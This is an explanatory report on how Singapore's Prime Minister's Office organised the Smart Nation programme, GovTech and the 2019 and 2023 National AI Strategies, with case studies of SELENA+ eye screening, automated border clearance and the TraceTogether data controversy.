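# Singapore's Prime Minister's Office, the Smart Nation programme and the National AI Strategy

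## The planning and digital offices in the Prime Minister's Office, 2014 to 2017

The Prime Minister's Office (PMO) of Singapore is a ministry-level body that serves the prime minister and houses units whose work cuts across other ministries. Since 2014, offices in or close to the PMO have run Smart Nation, a national programme to use digital technology in government, the economy and society, and have written the country's strategies for artificial intelligence. The first National AI Strategy appeared in November 2019 and the second in December 2023. Since February 2026, the prime minister has chaired a National AI Council that directs the country's AI agenda. The offices responsible for this work have been renamed and moved several times, and Smart Nation now belongs to a separate digital ministry, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *The Smart Nation vision*.

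Between 2014 and 2017, two lines of offices developed in the PMO. The Strategy Group planned for the whole government over the medium and long term. The Smart Nation offices planned and built digital systems, and the AI strategies later came out of this second line. Public documents credit the Smart Nation offices with the AI strategy, although the Strategy Group's name might suggest that it was responsible.

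### Ministries, statutory boards and the centre

A Singaporean ministry makes policy in its field under a minister, with a permanent secretary as its most senior civil servant. Statutory boards do much of the practical work of carrying out that policy. Each is a public agency overseen by a ministry, with its own Act of Parliament, chairperson, chief executive and staff.

Lee Hsien Loong, prime minister until 2024, explained the appeal of statutory boards to a room of technology founders in *Dialogue with PM Lee Hsien Loong at Camp Sequoia* (2017). His example was tax collection, which had been a division of the Ministry of Finance. The government complained for years that the division was slow and had hardly any computers, but nothing changed. It then separated the division from the ministry and made it a statutory board, free to recruit, computerise and rewrite its procedures, with a fee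 that rose with the tax it collected.

Autonomy of this kind makes coordination harder. Teo Chee Hean, then deputy prime minister and minister in charge of the civil service, told senior officials in April 2015 that Singapore had begun with a small, centralised government and handed more decisions to individual ministries and boards as public services multiplied (Teo, 2015, *Speech by Mr Teo Chee Hean at Administrative Service Dinner*). This worked well, he said, until more and more problems involved several agencies at once. By then the PMO already had departments to coordinate national security, research, population and climate change. Other means of coordination were spread across the centre of government. The Civil Service College's *Strategic in Outlook, Nimble in Execution* describes a policy office that looked ahead, a finance ministry that settled trade-offs through the budget, and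 a Public Service Division with some influence over where the government posted its rising officials.

Singapore's size makes central coordination easier than it would be in most countries. It has a single level of government, so central decisions need no bargaining with states or city councils. Lee (2015), in *Transcript of Speech by Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong at Founders Forum*, counted this as an advantage over other cities with similar ambitions, because a pilot that works can go national without delay. A wrong decision would take effect nationwide just as fast. *Evolving the Centre of Government* (2016), in the civil service's journal ETHOS, also saw a danger in loading too much onto the centre. It repeats a British parliamentary committee's verdict that the Cabinet Office in London had worked "less as an incubator and more as a dustbin", and advises central agencies not to do the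 ministries' work for them.

### The Strategy Group

The Strategy Group started work in July 2015. Three months earlier, Teo had said it would help the prime minister and cabinet settle priorities three, five or ten years ahead, and would have a say in how the government divided money, manpower and, where necessary, land or even carbon emissions. It would also work out responses to new problems that no ministry owned, then hand the result to the most suitable ministry. Teo's example was the Municipal Services Office, which began inside the PMO's Public Service Division and then moved to the Ministry of National Development. For current disputes that fell between agencies, the unit would bring the parties together and, if necessary, name one of them as owner. Ministries kept policy and delivery in their own fields, and Teo promised that the unit would stay small.

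The Head of Civil Service leads the group. Peter Ong, who then held that post, led it part-time for its first ten months because he was also the top official at the finance ministry. He gave up the finance post from 1 May 2016 to become Permanent Secretary (Strategy), according to Global Government Forum's *Changes announced among Singapore's most senior civil servants* (2016). By then the group had combined the ministries' plans into a policy agenda for the new term of government, as Teo told Parliament in *Speech by Deputy Prime Minister Teo Chee Hean at Committee of Supply* (2016).

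In August 2016 the Strategy Group took in the National Population and Talent Division and the National Climate Change Secretariat, both existing coordination units, according to its *Who We Are*. The climate secretariat is a fair example of how such a unit works. Teo (2017), in *Speech By Deputy Prime Minister Teo Chee Hean at Commitee of Supply*, described how agencies coordinated by the secretariat weighed each option for cutting emissions by its effect and its cost to the economy. The secretariat did not levy or enforce anything itself. The finance minister then announced a carbon tax, and the environment ministry prepared changes to the energy conservation law.

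The Centre for Strategic Futures (CSF), the government's foresight unit, is also part of the Strategy Group. The Ministry of Defence experimented with scenario planning in the late 1980s, and the government opened a Scenario Planning Office in the PMO in 1995, according to CSF's *Who We Are*. That office became the Strategic Policy Office in 2003. CSF began as its in-house think tank in 2009 and moved to the Strategy Group on 1 July 2015.

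The Centre for Strategic Futures (CSF) had nine staff on futures work, according to its May 2019 slides, *Foresight for Governance in Singapore*. They scan for developments that could upset current policy, ask agencies how ready they are, and pass the issue on to whoever should deal with it. One of their papers, on genetic tests that companies sell directly to consumers, led the health ministry to look at tightening the limits on insurers' use of genetic data. Every few years CSF also runs a larger exercise in which officials from many agencies write scenarios of the country's future. CSF doesn't build systems or allocate budgets, so its influence depends on whether other officials take up its ideas.

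### Smart Nation and GovTech

The digital work began earlier, on 24 November 2014, when Lee launched Smart Nation. The programme was meant to use sensors, apps and data to make daily life easier, help older people live safely at home and open up new business. In *Smart Nation Launch* (2014), Lee said that government departments were "all variously doing their own thing", and that the research institutes were doing theirs. Lee's answer was a Smart Nation Programme Office to gather ideas from across government, try out prototypes and put the good ones into use.

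Lee placed the Smart Nation Programme Office in the PMO "to make sure that it works". He put it under Vivian Balakrishnan, then minister for the environment and water resources, who reported to him on Smart Nation. By April 2015 the office had three priority areas: support for older people, transport, and a secure marketplace for data. In a speech that month, Teo mentioned the office as an existing unit that guided new areas of work through their early stages, and saw "no immediate need" to fold such units into the coming Strategy Group. The office was therefore separate from the Strategy Group from the start, and remained so when the group absorbed other PMO units in 2016.

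The government set up a new statutory board, the Government Technology Agency (GovTech), to build technology. In January 2016 the government decided to merge its infocomm and media regulators, and Digital News Asia's *New agency aims to be a 'govt startup' for Singapore's Smart Nation* reported that GovTech would split off as a separate agency and act as the government's chief information office. Its founding law, the *Government Technology Agency Act 2016*, is dated 1 October 2016 on Singapore Statutes Online. GovTech came under the Ministry of Communications and Information (MCI).

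According to the bill, which the opposition Workers' Party (2016) quoted in Parliament, GovTech would buy information technology for the public sector and could issue "directives, codes, standards and guidelines" on how public bodies used it. At its launch, GovTech (2016) also took responsibility for SingPass, the login that residents use for government services, and for a common platform to collect and share sensor data. It listed artificial intelligence and machine learning among its tools, three years before Singapore had an AI strategy.

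### The reorganisation of May 2017

By early 2017, the planning of digital government was split among the Programme Office in the PMO, a Digital Government Directorate in the Ministry of Finance, and a Government Technology Policy department in MCI. The agency that did most of the development work also reported to MCI.

Lee said publicly that the results were disappointing, telling the founders on 24 February, "We really are not going as fast we ought to." SingPass, he said, did not cover private services or even the semi-privatised public hospitals, whereas Estonia already had a digital identity that worked everywhere. Electronic payment was also patchy. At the ministers' weekly lunch, one of them collected the money, and the recent "great step forward" had been a request for cheques instead of cash. The technology journalist Siew (2017), in *Time for government agencies to be citizen-centric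 in Singapore's smart nation push*, called Lee's remarks a rare admission that the big bet needed changes. A week after Lee spoke, Teo told Parliament that responsibility for technology in the public service was "rather dispersed" and that a review was under way.

The PMO announced the outcome on 20 March in *Formation of The Smart Nation and Digital Government Group* (2017). On 1 May the Programme Office, the finance ministry's directorate and MCI's policy department merged into a small planning office in the PMO, the Smart Nation and Digital Government Office (SNDGO). GovTech moved from MCI to the PMO as SNDGO's implementing agency and remained a statutory board. SNDGO and GovTech together formed the Smart Nation and Digital Government Group (SNDGG).

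Tham (2017), in the original news report, *GovTech and two technology planning units to come under PMO*, gave SNDGO, the planning office, a combined headcount of 40 and GovTech, the implementing agency, 1,800 people, 45 times as many.

A ministerial committee chaired by Teo oversaw the group. MCI had just lost GovTech and a policy department, but it kept a say through its minister, Yaacob Ibrahim, who became deputy chairman. Balakrishnan, by then foreign minister, remained in charge of the Smart Nation initiative. The committee also included Ong Ye Kung, an education minister responsible for promoting innovation in the public service, and Janil Puthucheary, a minister of state. Janil took charge of GovTech and of aligning its plans with those of the media and infocomm regulator.

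Below the ministers, Ng Chee Khern oversaw both planning and building. The Public Service Division's *Permanent Secretary Appointment (20 March 2017)* confirms that he became Permanent Secretary (Smart Nation and Digital Government) and stayed on as chairman of GovTech's board. Ng, a former air force chief and former head of the defence ministry's Security and Intelligence Division, also remained permanent secretary for defence development.

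The ministers' reasons largely overlapped. Teo spoke of better central management and accountability and, according to *'Turbo' boost for Smart Nation drive*, a report in The New Paper, thought a central office could more easily make agencies integrate their work. Balakrishnan wanted quick and decisive delivery of three "signature programmes" (digital identity, e-payments and a national sensor network), according to GovInsider's *Singapore appoints Puthucheary as GovTech Minister, Agency moves to Prime Minister's Office*. A week later, OpenGov Asia (2017) reported, he added that the change would tighten the links between planning and implementation. He denied that the government was "on the back foot". Lee was blunter in Hanoi on 24 March. According to Joanna Seow's report for The Straits Times, Lee conceded that Singapore lagged other cities in payments, digital identity and the use of technology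 in transport, and called the loose coordination "frustrating".

An account from outside government identified a similar problem. Woo (2017), in *Singapore's Smart Nation Initiative*, a teaching case from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, found that different agencies led different Smart Nation projects and that this often produced administrative overlaps. Woo infers the overlaps from the way projects were divided among agencies and does not document particular cases of duplicated work, so their scale is unclear. Woo also reports the view that too little private participation had held the programme back, and that centralising might make this worse by strengthening the state's control of the digital sector. Reorganising government offices could address the overlaps but could do much less to increase private participation, and two of Balakrishnan's three programmes, identity and payments,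 depended on banks.

### Who set priorities, who built and who adopted

Digital identity shows how the new arrangement worked. Ministers made it a priority, and SNDGO had to set the policy, including how far the identity should reach beyond government services. GovTech built and ran the technology. It already managed SingPass, and Tham reported that it had engaged the security company Gemalto to try out a mobile identity in healthcare and banking. Other agencies had to connect their own services to the digital identity, but SNDGG did not take those services over. The Head of Civil Service told foreign officials on 3 May 2017 that agencies would still own and maintain most of them (*Digital Government Exchange 2017*, Ministry of Digital Development and Information).

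By then MyInfo, a service that fills in online forms with data the government already holds, had about 145,000 users and worked with 19 government digital services. The government planned to extend it to more than 150 by the following year. On the day of the speech, four banks began using it to open accounts without paper copies of identity cards or income statements. To help agencies share data safely, the government was also introducing APEX, a gateway that lets one agency's software request data from another's. More than 45 agencies use APEX, according to the World Bank.

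MyInfo predates SNDGO by a year, so its early growth was not a result of the reorganisation. In October 2016, under the older structure, the plan to extend MyInfo to banks needed a partnership between the Ministry of Finance, GovTech (then under MCI) and the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the financial regulator. After May 2017, the finance ministry's digital directorate and GovTech had the same permanent secretary, but the regulator and the banks remained outside the new structure.

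E-payments fitted the pattern less well. The main project of 2017 was a scheme that would let people send money to a mobile number instead of a bank account number. The banks' association led it, a local payments company developed it, and seven large banks were to offer it at launch. SNDGG's formal task was to promote e-payments in partnership with the regulator. "We cannot push for e-payments by ourselves," the Head of Civil Service said in the same speech.

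### What connected the Strategy Group and SNDGO

The Strategy Group and SNDGG were both in the PMO and shared a minister, Teo. He oversaw the Strategy Group, according to Eco-Business' *Teo Chee Hean*, and chaired the committee above SNDGG. He also chaired the National Research Foundation, which Woo lists as the lead agency for public investment in AI research at the time. Their senior officials overlapped less. The Head of Civil Service, who led the Strategy Group, explained SNDGG to foreign visitors, but SNDGG had its own permanent secretary, Ng.

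The closest documented link between the work of the Strategy Group and SNDGG is in a speech to Parliament. In *Excerpt of Speech by Deputy Prime Minister, Teo Chee Hean* (2018), Teo said the Strategy Group was working with other agencies on planning in areas from manpower to climate change, and ended the list with new opportunities in the "Digital and Future Economy". In the next sentence, he said the government had formed SNDGG to speed up Smart Nation, but he did not say how the two groups worked together.

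CSF's 2019 slides list a study of AI ethics and governance that grew out of the national scenarios, along with inter-agency groups on subjects such as the future of work. No available document links the study to a Smart Nation plan or to the AI strategy, though officials who later planned AI policy may well have read it. No available document describes the Strategy Group as directing SNDGO, where the government later placed its National AI Office.

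GovTech (2017) described the agency as joining a "new integrated strategy group" when it moved to the PMO. This potentially misleading phrase refers to SNDGG.

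## The first National AI Strategy and its projects, 2019 to 2022

SNDGO, the digital planning office in the PMO, published Singapore's first National AI Strategy in November 2019. The preparations had become public in February, when Balakrishnan told Parliament that an inter-agency taskforce would study AI that year (*COS Debate 2019 (Speech by Minister Vivian Balakrishnan)*, 2019). The taskforce would work out how Singapore could build AI as a "strategic capability" and become a trusted place to test and widely deploy AI systems. Balakrishnan did not name its members, but credited the AI work already under way to SNDGG, MCI and the economic agencies.

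Heng Swee Keat, then deputy prime minister and finance minister, launched the strategy on 13 November at a technology festival. Lee wrote the foreword, and Balakrishnan presented the plan in Barcelona six days later. SNDGO holds the document's copyright, and Global Government Forum's *Singapore AI strategy signals launch of dedicated unit* (2019) reports that SNDGO developed the strategy.

The strategy came with a new National AI Office inside SNDGO. The office had started work on 1 October, according to the launch release from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, formerly MCI), *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Unveiled* (2019). Its job was to set the national agenda for AI and bring researchers, companies and government agencies together around it. It was not responsible for building systems, so each project depended on whoever ran the relevant service.

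### What Singapore already had

The National Research Foundation had set up AI Singapore, a national research programme, in 2017. Its funding was S$150 million over five years, according to *Singapore Unveils National AI Strategy*, a summary by the consultancy Orissa International. AI Singapore pays for fundamental research and also works directly with companies. In its 100 Experiments scheme, a company brings a problem and part of the money, and AI Singapore supplies engineers, some of them apprentices. By November 2019 the scheme had taken on more than 38 projects, and companies were using the results of ten in production, according to Smart Nation Singapore's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*.

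In January 2019 the government published the Model AI Governance Framework, voluntary guidance for private organisations that use AI. It covers internal oversight, the level of human involvement in decisions, the management of data and models, and communication with customers. It does not cover the government's own use of AI. A second edition followed in 2020.

### Deployment before invention

SNDGO's goal was for Singapore to lead by 2030 in developing and deploying AI in sectors that matter to its citizens and businesses, with an emphasis on deployment. Smart Nation Singapore argued that the technology was often ready, and that the bottleneck was the ability to redesign processes, systems and regulation around it. A small country could not lead in every field of AI and would have to choose where to build its own expertise and where to use advances made by others. According to MDDI's *Singapore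 Sets Sights To Be A Global Hub* (2019), the government told foreign companies in Barcelona that Singapore's single layer of government was a reason to test products there. Lee had already counted this as an advantage in 2015.

The strategy named nine key sectors: transport and logistics, manufacturing, finance, safety and security, cybersecurity, smart cities and estates, healthcare, education, and government. Projects in these sectors were to follow SNDGO's three-stage "AI deployment loop". First, people in government, industry or research identify a problem that AI could help with and define it narrowly enough to work on. Developers then design, prototype and test a system. Finally, the organisation puts the system into regular use, extends it and keeps improving it. Lessons from use inform the next choice of problem. Each round was supposed to be shorter than the last, but SNDGO did not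 specify how long a round should take.

Alongside the projects, SNDGO promised to strengthen five "enablers", its word for conditions that AI development depends on:

- partnership between researchers, industry and government
- talent and education
- data architecture, meaning secure access to good data across sectors
- a "progressive and trusted environment", which covers regulation and public trust
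- international collaboration

### The S$500 million

When the strategy was launched, the government had already committed S$500 million to AI research, innovation and enterprise under its research plan for 2016 to 2020, known as RIE2020. Heng (2019), in *DPM Heng Swee Keat at the Singapore FinTech Festival*, used the past tense ("We have committed"), and MDDI called the money an "existing" investment. In 2021 the government told Parliament that it had invested over S$500 million in AI research over the previous five years, a period that began well before the strategy (MDDI's *MCI response to PQ on Initiatives to Develop AI Ecosystem* (2021)). Press accounts often present the S$500 million as the strategy's own budget. Global Government Forum, for example, reported that the strategy "allocates S$500m" to the nine sectors.

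The document makes one large commitment to future spending, S$200 million over five years for supercomputers and faster research networks, but gives no budget for the five projects.

### Five National AI Projects

The first projects covered five of the nine sectors. Only the border project had a numerical target, and only the education project had dates.

| Project | First step | Longer-term target |
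|---|---|---|
| Freight planning | Plan truck trips to and from the seaport; explore a shared data platform | Pool trucking jobs so that trucks carry paid loads both ways; extend the tools to air and land gateways |
| Municipal services | A chatbot that takes residents' reports and finds the right agency | Sensors that warn of faults, for example in lifts, before they occur |
| Chronic disease | Deploy SELENA+, which analyses photographs of the eye | Personal risk scores for diabetes, high blood pressure and high cholesterol |
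| Personalised education | Pilot automated marking of English in 2020 and adaptive mathematics lessons by 2022 | A learning path for each student, faster marking and an AI "learning companion" |
| Border clearance | Assess travellers' risk before they arrive | 100% automated immigration clearance, including first-time visitors |

### SELENA+ through the loop

The best-documented case is SELENA+, the Singapore Eye Lesion Analyser, which addresses diabetic retinopathy. In this condition, diabetes damages the blood vessels of the retina. *Two Singapore public healthcare AI applications for national screening programs* (Ta, Goh and colleagues, 2022) reports that between 20% and 40% of people with diabetes develop it and that it can cause blindness. Yearly screening catches it early, but someone has to read the retinal photographs. Since 2010, clinics had sent them to a central reading centre,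 where a trained technician checked every image and a more skilled one confirmed the suspicious cases. This became a lot of work as the programme grew from about 2,200 screenings in 2010 to more than 100,000 in 2019.

Eye doctors, medical researchers and computer scientists at the National University of Singapore had worked on automated reading since the early 2000s, long before the strategy. They trained SELENA+, a system of three neural networks, on images that the screening programme had collected between 2010 and 2013, and taught it to look for glaucoma and age-related macular degeneration as well. The first large trial started in November 2018 at six polyclinics, which are public primary care clinics. SELENA+ and human readers graded the same photographs from 38,215 cases. The health ministry's *Efficacy of the SELENA+ system* (2021) reported a preliminary finding that the system's accuracy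 was comparable to existing care for the more serious forms of disease.

Another question in the trials was how much of the work to automate. A 2020 cost analysis, which Ta and colleagues describe, compared full automation with a design in which SELENA+ does the first reading and a skilled human checks every case it flags. Full automation saves the human reader's wages, but it sends more healthy people to eye specialists, and those visits cost more than the wages, so the health system kept the human check. Later pilot results from 1,712 patients support that decision. Among people who did not need a referral, SELENA+ wrongly flagged about 18 in 100 and human graders about 3. It also caught slightly fewer of the people who did need one (94.7% against 98.9%), although it did better than the human graders on sight-threatening disease.

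To scale up, the national health technology agency, now called Synapxe, mainly had to connect the clinics' cameras, the image network, the AI system, the reading centre and the hospitals' referral systems. In September 2020, EyRIS, a company that the developers had founded, won a five-year contract to support SELENA+, according to Nova Hub's *EyRIS Awarded 5-Year Contract to Deploy SELENA+* (2020). Ta and colleagues report that almost all results now reach the clinic within 30 minutes, and two-thirds within 15. The human-only programme had usually taken less than a day, so the larger gain is probably in staff time. Synapxe's *About SELENA+* estimates that the system could cut workload by up to 50%, but this is not a measured result.

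The date of full deployment is uncertain. MDDI's *Two New National AI Programmes Launched* (2021) gives July 2021 for all 22 polyclinics and projects 120,000 patients a year. Yet on 5 July MOH still described the system as being on trial, with twelve polyclinics reached so far. Ta and several co-authors, who worked for the agency that installed the system, date full-scale use to January 2022. Even that may be too early for some clinics, because *Extending the diabetic retinopathy screening intervals in Singapore*, a cohort study, gives 2024 as the expected date for its four sites to adopt SELENA+ for routine screening. The most likely explanation is that the clinics had access to the system well before all of them relied on it.

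SELENA+ was successfully deployed, but SNDGO deserves only part of the credit because the trials began a year before the strategy appeared. SELENA+ also covers only part of the chronic disease project. It detects damage that diabetes has already done, whereas the project aimed to predict disease. Synapxe still lists a model that would estimate heart risk from eye photographs as future work. ACE-AI, which uses factors such as age and medical history to predict diabetes and high cholesterol, comes closer to the project's aim. MOH's *Becoming a Healthier Population* (2026) announced plans to give it to primary care clinics. According to VietnamPlus' *Singapore to use AI tool to boost cardiovascular risk screening*, more than 75% of the people it flags are expected to be diagnosed with one or both conditions within three years, and those flagged will be screened every year instead of every three.

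### Freight, municipal services and schools

There is less evidence on the freight and municipal projects, and most of it comes from the government's progress report of November 2021. In freight, the port operator PSA and the container depots' association had introduced a shared booking platform and a depot management system, which connect the port and the depots and help companies assign trucks. MDDI says these systems improved efficiency but gives no figures for waiting times or empty trips, and does not mention companies pooling jobs.

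Singapore's municipal agencies receive more than a million reports a year, and residents often do not know which of ten agencies and sixteen town councils to contact. The chatbot, Kaki, takes reports through WhatsApp and Telegram, asks for the details each case needs and passes the report to the right agency. This completed the project's first step. MDDI reported that agencies were responding faster, again without giving numbers, and listed no results from the fault-predicting sensors.

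The same report described pilots in every project as on track, but none of its examples of tools already in use with tangible benefits came from education.

### Border clearance

The border project took longer but has the clearest results. Since May 2024, all foreign visitors have been able to use automated lanes on arrival without enrolling first, according to the Immigration & Checkpoints Authority (ICA) in *Advancing the Next Chapter of the New Clearance Concept (NCC)* (2026). At Changi Airport, residents and departing visitors now clear immigration with a face and iris scan instead of a passport, which cut the average clearance time from 25 seconds to 10 (ICA, 2024). ICA has done this with fewer frontline officers, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *ICA Workplan Seminar 2026* (2026). ICA (2026) reported in its annual statistics that about 127 million of 245 million travellers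 cleared immigration without showing a passport in 2025.

ICA's statement that automated clearance now exists for all travellers is true of the lanes for individuals, but people in cars at the land crossings with Malaysia still go through counters with officers. ICA plans to introduce automated lanes for them from early 2027, first at Tuas, one of the two crossings. Three-quarters of all travellers use the land checkpoints, so the lack of automated car lanes leaves a considerable gap in a target of 100%.

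The project's first step, risk assessment before arrival, is also in use. A targeting centre analyses advance information on travellers, vehicles and cargo, and picks out some for closer checks. Officers refused entry to 45,700 foreign visitors in 2025, 38.3% more than in 2024, while the number of travellers rose by 6.3%. ICA attributes the increase to the centre and to better profiling by officers, but does not say how much each contributed. It also does not publish how many of the people flagged turned out to be harmless, so the targeting's accuracy cannot be judged from these figures.

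### New programmes and training

In November 2021 the government renamed the projects "National AI Programmes" and added two, for government and finance. That left manufacturing and cybersecurity as the only key sectors without one. The government also added S$180 million for AI research under the next research plan. The government programme included JumpStart, a GovTech system that recommends jobs and training. According to MDDI, JumpStart had led to more than 2,000 job placements. In finance, the first new tool was to help banks assess companies' environmental risks.

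Training had progressed unevenly by late 2021. SNDGO wanted to teach basic AI literacy to 100,000 adults and schoolchildren by 2025, and AI Singapore had reached more than 55,000. The target for professionals with basic AI coding skills was 25,000, also by 2025, but just over 5,000 had taken the course. Both counts include people who trained before the strategy. Huang Jue Jing, an official at the National AI Office, saw the next task as attracting leading AI specialists from abroad, who would bring their teams with them (City Perspectives' *Singapore's national AI strategy*).

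### TraceTogether and public trust

The strategy also promised that Singaporeans would trust the use of AI in their lives, and that the government would protect their privacy as it made more use of their data. The hardest test of that promise was TraceTogether, a contact-tracing app for the COVID-19 pandemic that was not an AI system. GovTech and the health ministry launched it in March 2020. Phones with the app exchanged Bluetooth signals and recorded which other users had been nearby, and people who caught the virus shared that record with contact tracers. In June 2020 Balakrishnan assured the public that the data was purely for contact tracing.

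On 4 January 2021 Desmond Tan, a minister of state for home affairs, told Parliament that the police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations. The Criminal Procedure Code gave them this power, as it allows them to demand almost any kind of evidence. By then more than three-quarters of residents had the app or an equivalent token. Balakrishnan said the next day that he had not thought of the code when he gave his assurance, and that as far as he knew the police had used the power once, in a murder case. He later told Parliament that he had learned of the problem in late October, more than two months before the public did, and took responsibility for the mistake. Ministers defended the access itself, arguing that the police should not have to ignore evidence of very serious crimes.

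Parliament amended the law on 2 February 2021 to let the police use contact-tracing data only for seven categories of serious offence, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and serious sexual crimes. Officials who misuse the data face a fine of up to S$20,000, two years in prison, or both. The amendment gave residents more protection than the code had, but less than the government had promised. It applied only to contact tracing, so the police kept their ordinary powers over other records, including the kinds of personal data that the national AI projects use.

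## The second strategy and the move to a digital ministry, 2023 to 2024

Singapore replaced its first AI strategy and reorganised the office behind it in the same few months. On 12 September 2023 the government announced that SNDGG, the digital group in the PMO, would merge with the digital side of MCI, the information ministry. MCI began to administer the merged body, the Smart Nation Group, on 23 October. On 4 December Lawrence Wong, then deputy prime minister and finance minister, launched the second National AI Strategy (NAIS 2.0). On 8 July 2024 MCI became the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI).

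The merger makes it harder to tell who wrote this strategy than who wrote the first. MCI and the Smart Nation Group jointly issued the launch release, MDDI's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2 to uplift Singapore's social and economic potential* (2023). The government's entry in an international policy database, OECD's *National AI Strategy 2.0* (2025), lists MCI as responsible for developing and implementing it. But Forbes, Brimble and Bin Zaid (2026), in *Using artificial intelligence to build a world-leading science and research ecosystem*, cite SNDGO, the old planning office, as the author. SNDGO's staff probably did much of the work before the merger and finished it afterwards. None of these sources mentions the Strategy Group.

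### Why the government wanted a new plan

The 2019 strategy came before the spread of generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request. According to the OECD entry, AI had since become more powerful and much easier to obtain, and the government wanted to work more closely with those who make and use it. Concern about safety had also grown, especially about large language models, which are so hard to inspect that users cannot be sure their output is accurate or lawful. Skilled people and computing resources were scarce and concentrated in a few companies and countries, and other small states were trying to attract them too.

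In his speech *Launch of Singapore's Second National AI Strategy*, Wong (2023) also discussed AI's effect on jobs. He said that research, coding and writing had been thought safe from automation but no longer were. Public officers were already using language models to draft replies to the public.

Wong credited the new strategy to consultations with more than 300 experts and organisations in Singapore and abroad, but did not say what their advice had changed. *AI for the Public Good, for Singapore and the World* (2025), a foreword in the civil service journal Ethos, reports 300 "engagements" with academics, technologists, industry leaders and governments.

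He spoke at the opening dinner of the first Singapore Conference on AI, which MCI and the Smart Nation Group organised with the Topos Institute. Over three days, more than 40 experts were to list the most important open questions about AI for the global good and consider how to measure progress on them.

### Three systems, ten enablers and fifteen actions

NAIS 2.0 has two goals. "Excellence" means becoming very good at a few areas of AI. "Empowerment" means helping people, businesses and communities to use AI with confidence and judgement. The government set out fifteen actions to take over three to five years and grouped them under ten enablers and three "systems". The table condenses the official summary, Smart Nation Singapore's *Harnessing AI for the public good*.

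| System | Enablers | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Activity Drivers | Industry, government, research | Centres of excellence; start-up accelerators; AI in public services; new research plans |
| People & Communities | Talent, capabilities, placemaking | Recruit leading AI specialists; train practitioners; spread AI among businesses; train workers by sector; open a dedicated AI site |
| Infrastructure & Environment | Compute, data, trusted environment, leader in thought and action | More computing power; privacy technology; access to government data; AI regulation; AI security; international partnerships |

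Only one action has a numerical target, which is to reach 15,000 AI practitioners. Wong defined them as data and machine-learning scientists and engineers, and said the target would more than triple their number. Singapore therefore had fewer than 5,000 and needed over 10,000 more. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Singapore National AI Strategy 2.0* (2023), begins with a larger AI Apprenticeship Programme, which gives people nine months of applied training. The programme has produced just over 600 graduates since 2018, according to Forbes and colleagues. The government also planned to use universities, retraining and recruitment from abroad, which would have to supply most of the new practitioners.

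Besides the practitioners, the government wanted a much smaller group of top researchers and product developers, whom it called "creators". A dedicated team would find them and help them settle. Creators could divide their time between Singapore and another country, or between a university and a company.

Many companies in Singapore were using AI for single projects or applications. The centres of excellence were meant to get them to base teams there that would develop models, build the infrastructure to run them and take responsibility for core AI products. The government would also explore centres for whole sectors, in which leading companies would identify useful problems and draw in researchers and other firms.

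All of this needed computing power, and graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that AI mostly runs on, were in short supply. The government planned to secure them through partnerships with chipmakers and cloud companies, and to set aside enough electricity and carbon budget for the data centres. Industry would use most of the supply, and the government would manage a small share for research, training and projects of public benefit. The government did not say how many chips it wanted, and Wong conceded that Singapore could not compete with the major powers in computing power.

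The plan for government data was more tentative. Malay Mail (2023) reported on launch day that such data could be "unlocked" for work on problems like population health and climate change. A proposed "data concierge" office would ask developers what they needed, find the right dataset and broker an agreement with the agency that held it. If the data did not exist, the office could ask an agency to collect it. But the government promised only to assess whether the office was feasible, and did not name any datasets it would open.

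The fifteen actions came without funding. Singapore's 2024 budget then included more than S$1 billion for AI, according to INTHEBLACK's *Singapore budget 2024* (2024).

### From projects to a system

The government described its change of approach as three shifts: from opportunity to necessity, from local to global, and from projects to systems. The last shift affected officials' work most. In 2019 they had chosen specific problems, such as border clearance or eye screening, and built AI for them. Now they were to improve the conditions for AI across the economy so that many more uses would follow.

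| | 2019 strategy | 2023 strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Main work | Five national projects, later seven programmes | Fifteen actions across government and the economy |
| Fields | Nine key sectors | Leading industries, public services, business functions and scientific research |
| Ambition | Lead in developing and deploying AI in chosen sectors by 2030 | Be world-leading in selected areas and contribute to breakthroughs |
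| Enablers | Five | Ten |
| Training | Basic AI literacy for 100,000 people and basic coding skills for 25,000 professionals by 2025 | 15,000 specialist practitioners |
| Research | Choose where to build expertise and where to use others' advances | Focus on AI that reasons, uses fewer resources, and is safe and trustworthy |

Talent, data, a trusted environment and international work appear as enablers in both strategies. The second strategy split the 2019 enabler for partnership between researchers, industry and government into three. It also added computing power as an enabler, although the 2019 strategy had already promised money for supercomputers. The other additions were capabilities, which covers businesses and ordinary workers, and "placemaking", a physical site where AI specialists could meet.

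A system is harder to assess than a project. Anyone can check whether travellers still need a passport at Changi, but what would count as failure is much less clear for an action such as strengthening the start-up ecosystem, especially as several actions commit the government only to "explore" or "consider" something.

The Tony Blair Institute approved of the change in *From Strategy to Synergy* (2023). It wrote that the government had treated AI in 2019 as an emerging technology to try out in particular settings, and now saw it as something to deploy in every sector. It called the 2019 strategy "largely successful", citing Singapore's high places in two international rankings. Those rankings compare countries, so they are weak evidence of what the 2019 projects achieved.

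The government's role was to "orchestrate" companies, agencies and researchers around useful problems. It would offer industry grants, computing power, suitable rules and introductions to partners. Public agencies would get central funding for promising uses of AI, help with sharing data, and access to computing power and engineers. The government kept the 2017 division of labour, so central offices would not run the resulting services. Agencies in fields such as health and education would write their own AI strategies, and the lead agency for each industry would plan training for that industry's workers.

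### Governance and risk

The government acknowledged a wide range of concerns about AI, from the quality of models to "loss of control and existential risks". For the near term, it gave priority to making systems reliable and preventing misuse. Reliability included avoiding bias and errors and aligning models with human and cultural values. Misuse included scams, cyberattacks, disinformation and attacks on models. None of the strategy's actions dealt specifically with loss of control, though the government promised to work with partners on research into alignment and ways of evaluating models.

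Most of the planned measures were voluntary. The government would update its Model AI Governance Framework and AI Verify, a toolkit for testing AI systems, to account for generative AI. It would clarify the responsibilities of the companies that build, supply and use a system. Requirements would vary with the risk, so an AI system that helps choose job candidates would need more care than one that improves a video game. Regulators would continue to handle AI in their own sectors and exchange information on a common platform. For security, the government planned technical guidelines and joint "red teams", which attack a system to find its weaknesses.

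Wong argued for a middle course. He said governments had largely left social media alone and "now, everyone is paying the price". He warned that an AI model that works 99% of the time could still cause a disaster in the remaining 1%. But he also said that regulators could not foresee all the uses of such a general technology, and that refusing to license a system without proof that it would cause no harm would probably "choke off all potential innovation".

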